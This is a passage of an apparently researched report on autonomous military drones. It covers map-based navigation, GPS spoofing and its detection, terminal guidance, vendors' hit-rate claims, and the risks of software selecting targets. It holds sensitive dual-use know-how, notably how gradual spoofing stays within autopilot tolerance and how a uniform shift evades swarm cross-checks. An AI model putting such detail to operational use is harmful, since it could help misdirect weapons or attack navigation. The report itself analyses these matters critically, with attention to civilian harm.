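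Patches of trees can look much alike, so the software used a particle filter, which tracks many possible positions at once. As the drone moved, the software shifted them all by the distance that visual-inertial odometry had measured and favoured those that fitted the height map. The positions often formed several clusters, and the software took the centre of the largest as its estimate of the drone's position.

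Werner and colleagues report two test flights before the competition and six flights during it:

| Terrain | Distance flown | Error with odometry alone | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest and open field (test) | 830 m | 8 m | 5 m |
| Forest and open field (test) | 495 m | 36 m | 13 m |
| Urban | 939 m | 31 m | 10 m |
| Urban | 1,023 m | 27 m | 6 m |
| Urban and open field | 872 m | 14 m | 11 m |
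| Forest | 1,256 m | 53 m | 7 m |
| Forest | 1,371 m | 8 m | 9 m |
| Urban and open field | 939 m | 9 m | 11 m |

The correction helped most when odometry had drifted furthest. On the last two flights, odometry was already good and the correction made the error slightly larger. Differences that small mean little, because the team had no satellite record of the competition flights and reconstructed the true paths from landmarks. On the second test flight, the team deliberately gave the software a starting position 32 metres off. The software had reduced the error to about 4 metres by the end, which suggests that the method can correct an existing error as well as prevent one.

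None of these flights came close to 9 kilometres. The drone moved at about walking pace, partly because its scanner mapped only a small area around it, and the flights of more than a kilometre ended because of drained batteries or technical faults. The compass was up to 30 degrees wrong in places, and odometry became much worse when the mounting that shielded the motion sensors from vibration failed. Only two of the other teams flew autonomously for more than 100 metres, and neither reached more than two waypoints. Some teams tried satellite-image matching, which was highly unreliable at that height.

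Taken together, the studies suggest that each method has its own weak ground:

| Method | How its error behaves | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Inertial navigation | Grows at least with the square of time | Long flights, cheap sensors, vibration |
| Visual odometry | Accumulates along the route | Night, fog, water, snow, uniform fields |
| Matching satellite images | Limited while matches succeed | Flying too low or too high, changed seasons, old images, night |
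| Matching building outlines | Limited, but slow to settle | Open country, patchy snow, destroyed or unmapped buildings |
| Matching heights | Limited near tall objects | Open fields and water, felled trees, demolished buildings |

A thermal camera can help at night, but its images don't look like daytime satellite photographs. Laser scanners work in the dark but add cost and weight to a drone that may fly only once.

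### Detecting spoofing

The filter's comparison of predicted and measured positions can also help the drone detect a false satellite position. If the motion sensors place the drone a kilometre from where the satellite receiver does, something is wrong. According to Jung, Hong and Yoon (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV*, the widely used autopilot program PX4 divides the gap between the two positions by the maximum gap it allows. If the result exceeds 1, PX4 ignores the measurement, and if this continues for long, it can treat the satellite receiver as faulty or spoofed.

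The autopilot has to tolerate some difference between satellite readings and its predicted position, because a very strict limit would make it reject good readings whenever wind or noise disturbed them. That tolerance lets slow spoofing through. If the false position moves away from the true one gradually, each reading differs from the prediction by no more than ordinary noise would cause. The filter accepts the reading and moves its estimate slightly in the same direction. The next prediction starts from the shifted estimate, so the gap between reading and prediction stays small while the drone gets further and further from its estimated position.

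Motion sensors alone are a weak check over a long flight. After ten minutes, the biased accelerometer in the earlier example could put the position estimate off by 1,800 metres, so it couldn't expose a false position a kilometre from the true one. Software can do better by tracking small disagreements over a longer period, because random noise should vary in direction while a slow attack keeps shifting the position the same way. Park and Yoo (2026) tested such a monitor in simulation in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*. It caught every slow attack, none of which set off the autopilot's built-in alarms, but it also raised a false alarm in one of ten runs without an attack. Even after a correct alarm, the drone still needs its true position, which a map match can supply.

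### Spoofing a whole swarm

Drones that fly together can check one another. If one drone's satellite position jumps but its measured distance to its neighbours doesn't change, the others can work out that its position is false. Park and Yoo studied what happens when an attacker shifts every drone's satellite position by the same amount. If the reported positions of two drones are x and y and the shift is c, then

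(x + c) − (y + c) = x − y

The shift cancels out in the drones' positions relative to one another, so any test that uses only those relative positions misses it, however many drones take part. In the simulations, existing tests of this kind did little better than chance.

The defence is an anchor, a source of absolute position that doesn't depend on satellites, such as a camera that recognises a landmark at a known place. The measured distances between the drones determine the shape of the formation, and the anchors determine where that shape lies on the map. One trustworthy anchor is enough to reveal that all the drones' positions have been shifted by the same amount. Recovering every drone's position takes at least three anchors that don't lie in a straight line, because with only two, the formation and its mirror image fit the measurements equally well.

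In a simulation of eight drones, four of them with anchors, spoofing moved the satellite positions by about 10 metres. The method recovered the positions of all the drones, including those without anchors, to within about 0.4 metres. The protection depends on the anchors being accurate and independent. The error stayed near 0.3 metres when a quarter of the anchors gave false positions, but rose to 2.3 metres when half did. An anchor that drifts in step with the attack can hide it completely. Camera anchors also need landmarks in view, so they share the problems of map matching, and a swarm over open water may have no landmarks to use.

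Shifting a large swarm by exactly the same amount is an idealised attack, however. In a follow-up, Park and Yoo (2026), in *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax*, point out that real spoofing transmitters would be only a few kilometres away, far closer than the satellites. A satellite signal reaches a swarm as an almost flat wave, but a signal from nearby arrives noticeably curved. A drone at distance q from the centre of the swarm, measured across the signal's path, receives it late by an extra path length of about

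q² ÷ (2 × d)

where d is the distance to the transmitter. For a drone 45 metres from the centre and a transmitter 5 kilometres away, this is 20 centimetres. The attacker can delay the whole signal, but the delay is the same for every drone and leaves the curve unchanged.

In simulations with 16 drones, a test for this curve detected such an attack in 13 to 60 per cent of ten-second periods in straight flight. It detected the attack in every period when the formation turned and the drones had very precise receivers. An earlier countermeasure detected at most 5 per cent. The new test needs no extra antennas or anchors, but it only detects the attack, so the swarm still needs an independent reference to find its position. Neither study used real drones or transmitted signals, and neither shows how well these defences would work amid battlefield reflections and interference.

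### Routing around the jamming

Drones can also avoid the areas where jamming is worst. Ukraine's defence ministry says its planners use software before launch to choose routes around known Russian jammers and air defences. These routes go out of date when the enemy moves a jammer or switches on a new one.

In July 2026 two American defence companies, L3Harris and Shield AI, tested whether drones could reroute in flight. L3Harris supplied DiSCO, a system that collects and shares information about radio emitters, and Shield AI supplied Hivemind, software that flies aircraft without a pilot. The companies had tested the combination in simulation in February. On the live test range, drones detected and classified previously unknown emitters and shared the results through DiSCO. Hivemind, running on an L3Harris Green Wolf drone, then routed the drones behind them through a safer area without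 human input, according to L3Harris (2026).

The companies have a product to sell, and they published no figures for the number of drones, the accuracy of the emitter locations or the rate of false alarms. The flight therefore shows that the parts can work together, but not how reliably. The drones also had to pass the information to one another, and if jamming cut that connection too, those behind would keep to their old route. Green Wolf carries equipment for electronic attack as well as detection, but L3Harris describes only one response in detail, the change of route.

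### Who still chooses the target

None of these navigation systems selects the drone's target. If a person chose a fuel depot before launch, the target is still that person's choice, however the drone navigates there.

Errors in automated navigation can still change what the drone hits. A position error of 40 metres, at the upper end of Terlizzi and Fathian's results, could put a warhead into the house next to the depot. A spoofer who shifts the drone's estimated position also shifts the point of impact. The software has not selected the house in either case, but no person has approved an attack on it. Carrying out a human decision therefore depends on reliable navigation, and a person who sends a drone to fixed coordinates needs to know how large its position error may be when it arrives.

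Navigating and choosing a target also become harder to separate when people give the drone an area instead of a target. Ukraine's defence ministry describes drones that operators fly to a chosen grid square, where onboard software takes over both navigation and the search for military equipment. Civilian competitions have also moved towards tasks that combine the two. In the second SPRIND contest, which ended in August 2026, one task was to find an injured person in a blue shirt in a wooded area. SPRIND (2026) reports that the winning drone kept following a moving person who hid and set off smoke. The drone could use its own position to reach the right wood, but it needed separate software to decide which person to follow.

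## Terminal guidance onto a target a person has chosen

Terminal guidance, which Ukrainian soldiers call last-mile guidance, tracks an object the pilot has marked and steers the drone into it. The target remains the pilot's choice only if the drone hits that object.

### From mark to impact

In 2025 a Ukrainian pilot known as Lipa attacked a warehouse near the Russian border where a Russian drone team seemed to be hiding. Jammers had already stopped two attempts with ordinary quadcopters. This time he flew a Bumblebee, a jam-resistant quadcopter from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes how Lipa and his navigator checked the camera picture against a map, locked onto one side of the building and flipped a switch that handed control to the software. The drone lost contact on the way down but carried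 on and exploded against an outside wall. Another drone filmed the hit, but it was unclear whether anyone inside had been hurt.

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how a pilot uses VGI-9, one of the most widely used systems. The pilot flies the drone by hand to the area and searches for a target through the camera, with an enlarged view in the corner of the screen. If jamming disrupts the link on the way, the pilot can switch on a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jammed area. Once the pilot has confirmed a target and locked on, the software flies the final dive. While the link lasts, the pilot can still adjust the aim, for example towards the thinnest armour on a tank.

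Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes what the pilot saw during one such attack, based on video that Russian forces intercepted. The screen showed a lost signal several times during the approach. Then a guidance menu appeared, and six seconds later the message changed from "Aim" to "Attacking". The pilot had to fly the drone manually until then, so the guidance would never have started if jamming had permanently cut the link a little earlier.

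WhoWhatWhy attended a test near Kyiv in which a drone dived at an old Lada until its operator took back control just before impact, which would have been impossible without a link to the drone.

### Following pixels and following objects

A video is a series of still pictures, and the software has to find the target again in each one. The simplest method is to store a small patch of the picture around the pilot's mark. In the next picture, the software searches near the patch's last position for the area that most resembles it, and moves the mark there. The software doesn't need to identify what is in the patch, so it can follow a tank, a doorway or a bush equally well.

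The target's appearance changes as the drone gets closer, so the software has to keep refreshing the stored patch. If it refreshes too rarely, the patch no longer matches the target. If it refreshes with every picture, small errors add up and the patch gradually takes in more of the background.

Alternatively, the software can follow an object it recognises. A neural network trained on many pictures of vehicles outlines every vehicle it finds, and the software picks the one that best continues the target's previous outline. This method works better when a vehicle turns to show a different side, but it works only for the kinds of object in the training pictures.

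Many systems seem to combine patch matching with object recognition. The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics calls its lock "pixel lock", which suggests patch matching, but its chief executive told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that its systems may also include a model that recognises military equipment (*Ukraine's Pursuit of Drone Autonomy*). TFL-1, a guidance module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, has three modes, for manual tracking, AI targeting and armoured vehicles, according to Velhan in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*.

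Object recognition can also change which target the pilot's mark selects. Mex, the pilot who told Reuters about his 20-kilometre strike on an apparent tank, said that his system recognises cars and motorcycles and will adjust a rough mark to fit the vehicle. This helps when the target is a speck on a poor screen. But if two cars are close together, or the pilot meant the dugout beside the car, the software determines which object is treated as the pilot's choice.

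Both methods need the target to span enough pixels in the image. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* quotes a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard who said that detection quickly becomes unreliable when the target is only a few pixels wide. If a camera spreads 1,280 pixels across a 90-degree view, a vehicle 6 metres long spans about 10 of them at 400 metres and only 4 at 1,000 metres. A longer lock range therefore depends on better optics as much as on better software, and good thermal cameras are expensive.

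### Steering towards a collision

Tracking gives the target's direction, and the drone then needs a path to it. Pointing the drone straight at the target works for a parked lorry. If the lorry is crossing the drone's path at 36 kilometres an hour, a drone 500 metres away and flying at 90 kilometres an hour takes about 20 seconds to arrive, and the lorry moves about 200 metres in that time. A drone that always points at the lorry ends up chasing it from behind and has to turn hardest just before it arrives.

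Sailors know that if another ship keeps getting closer while its compass bearing stays the same, the two ships will collide. Proportional navigation uses this rule to cause a collision. The software measures how fast the direction to the target is changing and turns the drone the same way, more sharply when the change is faster. When the direction stops changing, the drone is on a collision course and can fly straight. If the target brakes or turns off, the direction starts to change again and the drone turns again, so the software doesn't have to predict where the target is going. The method suits a camera, which measures direction well but distance badly.

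Homing missiles have steered this way since the 1950s. CSIS says The Fourth Law's module uses one algorithm to track the target and another to fly the drone, but doesn't name the steering rule.

Steering on board also avoids the radio link's delay, which CSIS puts at two to three seconds. The lorry in the example travels 20 to 30 metres in that time, so even a pilot who reacts perfectly to the picture on the screen aims at where the lorry was.

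### How a lock goes wrong

NORDA showed The New York Times a drone that chased a car around farmland for half an hour, and the driver never got away from it. The newspaper noted that the test was easy because the car was alone and slow, the flights took place in daylight, and no trees or power lines were in the way.

Tracking a vehicle in traffic is harder. When two similar lorries pass each other, the tracked patch briefly contains parts of both, and the best match afterwards may be the wrong lorry. Object recognition doesn't prevent this, because it can establish that something is a lorry but not that it is the same lorry as before. If the lock shifts from an army lorry to a civilian one, the drone attacks a vehicle that neither the pilot nor the software selected as a target.

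Laser guidance avoids the problem by having an operator hold a dot of laser light on one particular truck or boat, which the weapon then homes in on. An engineer quoted by NAVSEA, the US Naval Sea Systems Command, said that the dot tells the weapon "this is your target, not the one to the left". But someone with a clear view of the target has to keep the laser on it until impact, and terminal guidance is meant to remove the need for such continuous human involvement.

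A target can also disappear behind trees, smoke or a building. The software can assume that the vehicle is still moving as before and look for it where it should come out. The pilot's choice still holds if the same vehicle reappears, but the lock may shift to another vehicle if that one comes out first. If the drone instead flies on to where it last saw the target, it is attacking a piece of road, although the pilot approved an attack on a vehicle. Designers can make the drone break off, but then it wastes an attack whenever a tree blocks its view.

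The target's apparent size changes fastest near the end of the approach. At 90 kilometres an hour, the drone takes ten seconds to close from 500 metres to 250, doubling the target's apparent size, but only one second to double it between 50 metres and 25. An object that was a small blob now fills much of the picture, and the tracked point may slip from the turret to the tracks or the ground alongside. CSIS says that operators expect a hit within a "reasonable impact radius", which is accurate enough to hit a tank or a trench but not the target's weakest point. With an error of this size, the drone usually still hits the object the pilot chose, but that choice may not protect a person standing next to it.

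Wind can make a drone miss even when its lock on the target is perfect. A Ukrainian soldier with the call sign Bison told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that gusts near the ground sometimes carry a drone off course, and that the algorithm can't start a second pass.

The pilot may also mark the wrong thing. The pilot's choice then fully determines the result, so a drone that works correctly will carry out the mistake. CSIS notes that many drones still use cheap analogue video with poor resolution, and that both armies put out inflatable tanks and dummy guns. The lock also doesn't distinguish between friendly and enemy vehicles. During NORDA's test, the pilot turned the drone around and the screen briefly showed the van he was sitting in as a target he could lock onto.

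Better tracking reduces the first few failures but doesn't help when a person has marked the wrong target. It may even make that mistake more harmful, because a jammed manual drone would probably have crashed before reaching the target.

### Systems in use

Terminal guidance was rare until recently. Of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine ordered in 2024, only 10,000 (about 0.5 per cent) definitely had AI guidance, according to a study reported by Breaking Defense (2025).

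NORDA sent the first version of Underdog, a module for other companies' drones, to the front in mid-2023. Its chief executive told ITKeyMedia that the company then spent eight months fixing faults that no laboratory could have reproduced. Early modules could lock onto a target from 400 metres. That range had reached 2,000 metres by summer 2025, and NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules by the end of that year. Even if all of them had gone onto FPV drones, they would have equipped only about 1 per cent of the 4.5 million that Molloy counts for 2025. DroneXL (2026), summarising the New York Times investigation, reports more than 30,000 AI-equipped weapons from another Ukrainian company, X-Drone.

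In November 2025, Velhan said that TFL-1 took over for the last 400 to 500 metres. It cost $50 to $100, and about 20 brigades were using it. In July 2026, DroneXL (2026) reported that the Kolibri 10 Advance, a new FPV drone with the module built in, could lock on from up to 1,000 metres, including onto a vehicle moving at 80 kilometres an hour. These are the developers' own maximum ranges, and low light or a partly hidden target would presumably shorten them.

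The number of TFL-1 modules in service is uncertain. In March 2026 the company said only that it had sent "more than thousands", according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted by skybrian. DroneXL, citing the Ukrainian outlet The Defender, says factories now fit tens of thousands a month. At 20,000 a month, TFL-1 alone would equip about 5 per cent of FPV drones at the 2025 rate of production. Reuters counted dozens of Ukrainian guidance systems in November 2025, some installed in thousands of drones, so the share of FPV drones with any such system could be much higher.

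Developers outside Ukraine also build such guidance into their drones. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reported that Russian developers had started serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target its operator has chosen. AV's *2025 Product Catalog* (2026) advertises "tap-to-target guidance" on the American Switchblade loitering munition, whose operator picks the target on a tablet.

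The big change in 2026 was the move to longer ranges. Trench Art dates the large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 on short-range FPV drones and to 2026 on fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones. From spring 2026, these larger drones attacked Russian supply convoys up to about 240 kilometres behind the front. Pavlo Laktionov, deputy commander of Ukraine's 412th Nemesis Brigade, said in Ukrainska Pravda's *Every third sortie results in a hit* (2026) that optical guidance onto a marked target was already essential for drones of this class. Companies had been preparing for this. Kohanets's *New AI-Guided Drone System Helps Ukraine Bypass Russian Jamming* describes lock-on software for mid-range loitering munitions from DoD Solution, a Lviv firm.

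The best-known drone of this class is the Hornet, another product of Schmidt's venture. France 24 examined 13 videos of its strikes and placed nine of the strikes more than 80 kilometres behind the front, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. Ukrainian units chose which videos to post, so they show how far the Hornet can reach but not how often it hits. An analyst quoted in the same article says the Hornet can also select its own target, which would go beyond terminal guidance.

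### What the hit rates measure

Companies sell these modules mainly on their hit rates, and no neutral body seems to have measured them. Defence Matters pointed out that nobody had published independent test data for TFL-1 when its mass production began. The main claim for the module comes from Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law and told Litnarovych in September 2025 that it made strikes two to four times as effective. The other figures come from interviews, a sales brochure and the units that fly the drones:

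| Claim | Who says so | Baseline | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 times as effective (TFL-1) | The company's chief executive, in Litnarovych | No rate given | Strikes by combat brigades |
| 70 to 80 per cent | CSIS, from interviews with soldiers, officials and manufacturers | 10 to 20 per cent | Hits within a "reasonable radius" |
| Over 70 per cent (Bumblebee) | A sales pamphlet, in DroneXL | None given | Direct hits under autonomous guidance |
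| 10 out of 10 (TFL-1) | Test data from a front-line unit, in Velhan | None given | The first ten launches |
| About half of 20 (TFL-1) | A Nemesis pilot, in Velhan | None given | The first 20 strikes |
| About one in three | Nemesis's deputy commander, in Ukrainska Pravda | None given | All mid-range sorties |

The hit rate implied by Azhnyuk's claim of a two- to fourfold gain depends on the baseline. He told WhoWhatWhy that only about 10 per cent of human-controlled drones hit, which implies 20 to 40 per cent with the module, far below 70 or 80. Front-line operators told CSIS that most cheap FPV missions succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, and those of highly skilled pilots 30 to 50 per cent. A fourfold gain for skilled pilots would mean a hit rate above 100 per cent. Defence Connect's *The Fourth Law announces successful results with FPV drone final approach autonomy* reports that the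 company has also claimed a gain of two to five times.

CSIS's figures aren't quite consistent either. A rise from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent is an increase of between 3.5 and 8 times, but the study gives it as three to four. An unnamed Ukrainian official had already predicted an 80 per cent hit rate to Reuters in 2024, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*.

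Hit rates also depend on which flights are counted. If a unit launches 100 guided drones, 50 get close enough to lock on, and 40 of those hit, the hit rate is 80 per cent per lock but 40 per cent per launch. Comparing the per-lock rate with a manual rate that includes every drone lost on the way would overstate the module's hit rate by a factor of two.

The two small samples for TFL-1 fit a wide range of true rates. A system that hits 80 per cent of the time has about a one-in-nine chance of hitting ten out of ten, and ten hits out of 20 could easily come from a true rate anywhere between 30 and 70 per cent. Velhan, who was summarising a report in Le Monde, doesn't say how the crews chose those missions. The highest published rate is even less informative because it is a best result and not an average. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's first deputy prime minister, credited Schmidt's Merops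 interceptor with rates "as high as" 95 per cent.

Laktionov's figure is the most useful because it covers whole sorties, including those in which Russian air defences shot down the drone or it never found its target. He also distinguishes between damaging a target and destroying it. But his brigade saves these expensive aircraft for valuable targets that reconnaissance has already located, so one in three is not a rate for drones in general. Because the figure measures the whole operation, it doesn't isolate the effect of the guidance. He has an interest in making his brigade look effective, though less reason than a manufacturer to praise the module.

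The soldiers' figures, between a third and a half, are lower than the sellers' but well above the 10 to 15 per cent typical of manual FPV missions. The comparison is rough because the drones and missions differ. A smaller gain than advertised would still be worth paying for. If the module adds 10 per cent to the price of a drone and doubles its hit rate, each hit costs 45 per cent less.

Technicians who work with drones that have terminal guidance told The New York Times that these weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than drones flown by a skilled pilot. Ukrainian soldiers who tested the HX-2, an AI-equipped strike drone from the German company Helsing, reported crashes soon after take-off and a low hit rate, according to DW. Helsing disputes this and calls the first results encouraging. The case for terminal guidance is therefore strongest when the pilot is inexperienced or about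 to lose the link.

For human control, how often a guided drone hits something other than the object its pilot marked matters more than its hit rate. The hit rate doesn't show this, because a drone that lands in an empty field and one that strikes the next car in the queue both count as misses. If the link has failed and no second drone is watching, the crew may never find out which happened.

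## Target recognition: when the drone chooses the target

In terminal guidance, a pilot marks the object to attack. When a drone selects its own target, a person gives it an area to search, a class of objects such as "tank", or both, and the software picks the individual object. The person may have good reasons for wanting to destroy tanks near a certain village, but has not seen the tank that the drone hits and may not know whether any tanks are there.

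Software can recognise objects without choosing a target. In a test described in NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), a drone with The Fourth Law's guidance module could recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects, but a pilot chose which car it would chase.

Software can also home in on a marked object without recognising it. Russia's Molniya, a cheap foam-and-plywood attack drone, works this way in its standard form, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. In both cases a person picks out the particular object, although people call both kinds "AI drones".

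### Detection, classification and thresholds

Detection means finding and locating objects of interest in a picture, and classification means assigning each one to a category. Most current systems do both at once with a neural network. Engineers train the network on thousands of pictures in which people have drawn a box around each object and labelled it, adjusting the network until its boxes and labels come close to the human ones. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* gives "military truck", "person" and fuel storage tanks as typical categories.

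In flight, the network produces many candidate boxes for each camera image and gives each box a score for every category. The software discards boxes scoring below a set threshold and merges those that overlap on the same object. If several objects remain, the software picks one using a ranking rule, for example by choosing the type that the mission planner put first. The tracker then follows that object as it would one marked by a pilot.

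A score of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance of being right only if engineers have checked the scores against pictures like those the drone now sees. The network also has no category for things that nobody labelled. If it has learned only tanks and lorries, a tracked excavator may score highly as a tank because that is the closest label.

Lowering the threshold makes the drone miss fewer real targets but flag more harmless objects. Whoever sets it before launch therefore decides how many wrong attacks to accept for each right one, without knowing which objects the drone will attack by mistake.

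### Outside the training conditions

A network learns whatever features separated the categories in its training pictures, which may not be the features a person would use. If most of the tanks stood on mud and most of the cars on asphalt, the network may rely partly on the ground to tell them apart. Testing it on pictures from the same collection won't reveal this, because those pictures share the same pattern.

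In war, a drone encounters many scenes unlike those in its training images. Snow, smoke and low sun change a vehicle's colours and outline, and nets and branches hide its edges. The drone may fail to recognise a tank that has lost its turret, or mistake a burnt-out one for a target. More varied training images can reduce these errors.

They help much less when the picture lacks the necessary information. A good inflatable tank has the shape and colours of a real one. An army and a haulage company may drive the same model of lorry, and no amount of training on its shape will show who owns it.

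The published evidence from the front is mostly anecdotal. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. The footage doesn't show whether recognition or tracking failed. A Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that the cameras on FPV drones couldn't recognise targets at 500 metres.

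Developers try to close the gap by retraining quickly. The Swedish company Scaleout Systems claims that it can adapt a model trained in the desert to a city within a day with new sensor data, according to 24 Канал. Even if it can, the new data needs correct labels. The earlier test results also no longer apply to the retrained model, so an army that updates its software every day may not know the error rate of the version it is using.

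### When false alarms outnumber real targets

Even accurate software makes many mistakes when real targets are rare. Suppose a drone searches a district with 10 military vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones. Its software detects 95 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the civilian ones:

correct detections = 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

false detections = 0.01 × 1,000 = 10

On average, the software flags 19.5 vehicles, of which 49 per cent are military. If the drone encounters the vehicles in random order and attacks the first one it flags, it is slightly more likely to hit a civilian vehicle than a military one. A manufacturer could still accurately advertise a 95 per cent detection rate and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate.

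Raising the threshold improves the result at the cost of missed targets. With invented but plausible error rates, the trade-off in the same district looks like this:

| Threshold | Military vehicles detected | Civilian vehicles wrongly flagged | Military share of all flagged vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.9 (99%) | 50 (5%) | 17% |
| Middle | 9.5 (95%) | 10 (1%) | 49% |
| High | 8 (80%) | 1 (0.1%) | 89% |

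The mix of traffic matters just as much. If the district held 10 military and 10 civilian vehicles, 99 per cent of detections at the middle threshold would be correct. A good result on a test range with little civilian traffic therefore doesn't show that the drone would be as accurate on a busy supply road, and the choice of search area strongly affects who gets hurt.

The example also assumes that every civilian vehicle has the same 1 per cent chance of a false alarm. Suppose instead that 50 of the 1,000 are lorries of a model the army also uses, and that the software flags them as often as it flags military vehicles. It would then flag 47.5 of these lorries and 9.5 of the other civilian vehicles, and only one flagged vehicle in seven would be military. A test that used mostly family cars would not reveal this problem.

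A false-alarm rate per picture differs from a rate per vehicle, because the drone sees each vehicle in many pictures. If the software had a 1 per cent chance of mistaking a civilian vehicle for a target in each picture, and the errors were independent, it would flag 26 per cent of civilian vehicles at least once in 30 pictures. Requiring several detections in a row removes most random errors but not persistent ones, because a car that resembles a military jeep in one picture usually resembles it in the next.

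Proving that the software is good enough takes a lot of testing. For 95 per cent of the flagged vehicles in the district to be military, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in 2,000 with the detection rate unchanged. To be 95 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate was no higher than that, testers would need to show the software about 6,000 civilian vehicles without a false alarm, and the result would hold only for similar vehicles and conditions.

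Human pilots also misidentify vehicles, especially on poor video. International Business Times reports that developers argue software can recognise objects more precisely than a remote pilot. That is plausible for a small shape in a clear picture, because software on the drone processes the image before a weak radio link degrades it. But a pilot may know things that the picture doesn't show, such as when a bus leaves the village. Finding out which makes fewer harmful errors would require testing pilots and software on the same mixed traffic.

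### Why people are harder to classify than vehicles

An object identified as a lorry will still be one when the drone reaches it, but a person's legal status can change during the approach, often with nothing in the picture to show it. The law of armed conflict protects civilians except while they take a direct part in the fighting. It also protects fighters who surrender or whose wounds have put them out of action. The category "person" covers all of these people, as well as soldiers who may lawfully be attacked.

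Posture and clothing are poor guides to whether a person is a legitimate target. A soldier lying still may be badly wounded or may be hiding from the drone, and one with raised arms may be surrendering or aiming at it. A farmer may wear camouflage clothing. A human observer may work out what is happening from what the person did a minute earlier, how they respond to the drone and who else is there. Software that looks for objects in single pictures has none of this context.

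Longer video would supply some of the missing information, but developers would still need examples of surrender and injury filmed from above in many settings. Such footage is scarce, and the people who label it may not know whether someone was really surrendering or wounded. Without that knowledge, developers cannot measure how often the software classifies such cases correctly.

Restricting a drone to tanks avoids most of this problem, though the crew may be trying to surrender or civilians may be standing alongside.

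### What developers have advertised and demonstrated

A claim that a drone can choose targets is weaker evidence than a flight in which it did so, and a successful flight doesn't show that an army lets the drone attack without approval. Some of the boldest claims have little evidence to support them. The Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted cooperating swarms since 2021, but CSIS found no evidence that it had fielded one. In May 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital transformation minister, announced a "mother drone" that could find targets up to 300 kilometres away and strike them with two FPV drones. The Institute for the Study of War judged that its degree of autonomy was unclear.

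Sellers also describe recognition in ways that make it unclear who chooses the target. Yaroslav Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law told NPR that recognition software allows a drone "to choose a target autonomously". But his head of testing said people select the targets, and Azhnyuk said drones that designate their own targets were still some years away.

Other drones are advertised as recognizing targets but leave the decision to an operator. According to a sales pamphlet quoted by DroneXL, the Bumblebee highlights soldiers, bunkers, vehicles and drones before a pilot notices them. *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a source close to the maker, who said that the operator then chooses among them and that the company doesn't support fully autonomous selection. Russia's Ovat-S also identifies targets by itself but attacks only after an operator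 confirms one, according to *New Russian Drones “Reshape” Ukraine War*, an EurAsian Times opinion article that mostly repeats developers' claims.

In a Swedish test in January 2026, the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors and Scaleout flew a low-cost loitering munition. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the drone searched for about 200 seconds, located several possible targets and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive, completing the mission in less than 320 seconds.

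People had limited the drone's choice beforehand. They set the parameters that made such a vehicle the preferred target. The drone also relied on a human-drawn map (Amir, 2026, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*). A pilot stood by to take over if something went wrong.

The flight showed that a small onboard computer can carry out every step from search to attack. It didn't show how often the software would choose the wrong target, since one success on a prepared range could occur even with a high error rate. It also didn't test the software among hundreds of civilian vehicles. No combat use or NATO order had followed by the time of the Tom's Hardware report.

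### The Hornet

Ukraine has used the Hornet, the mid-range attack drone from Eric Schmidt's venture, on a far larger scale. In *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, Rozouvan (2026) cites a defence source who said that Ukrainian forces had launched more than 10,000 in three months, about 110 a day, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. Janes, the defence publisher Rozouvan writes for, says the Hornet's optical system can detect, track and engage targets autonomously. Neither statement shows whether a person approved each target.

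Published accounts conflict on how the target is chosen. The Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media reports that the software highlights objects and an operator, connected through Starlink, approves a target before the drone attacks. But Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, described Ukraine launching hundreds of drones towards "a rough target area" more than 100 miles away and using AI to direct them onto military targets as they found them (BBC, relayed in Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). Brown added that the system had trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. Such footage helps the drone find military lorries, but to avoid civilian ones it also needs training on many pictures of ordinary traffic.

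Both accounts may be accurate. Operators could approve targets while Starlink works, and the software could select them when it doesn't. Different units or software versions could also follow different rules. These explanations are guesses, because Perennial Autonomy doesn't disclose even the drone's general specifications, according to Militarnyi's *American Hornet*. The company's reported opposition to autonomous selection supports the account in which operators approve targets, but the source was speaking about the Bumblebee, and customers may not follow the company's policy.

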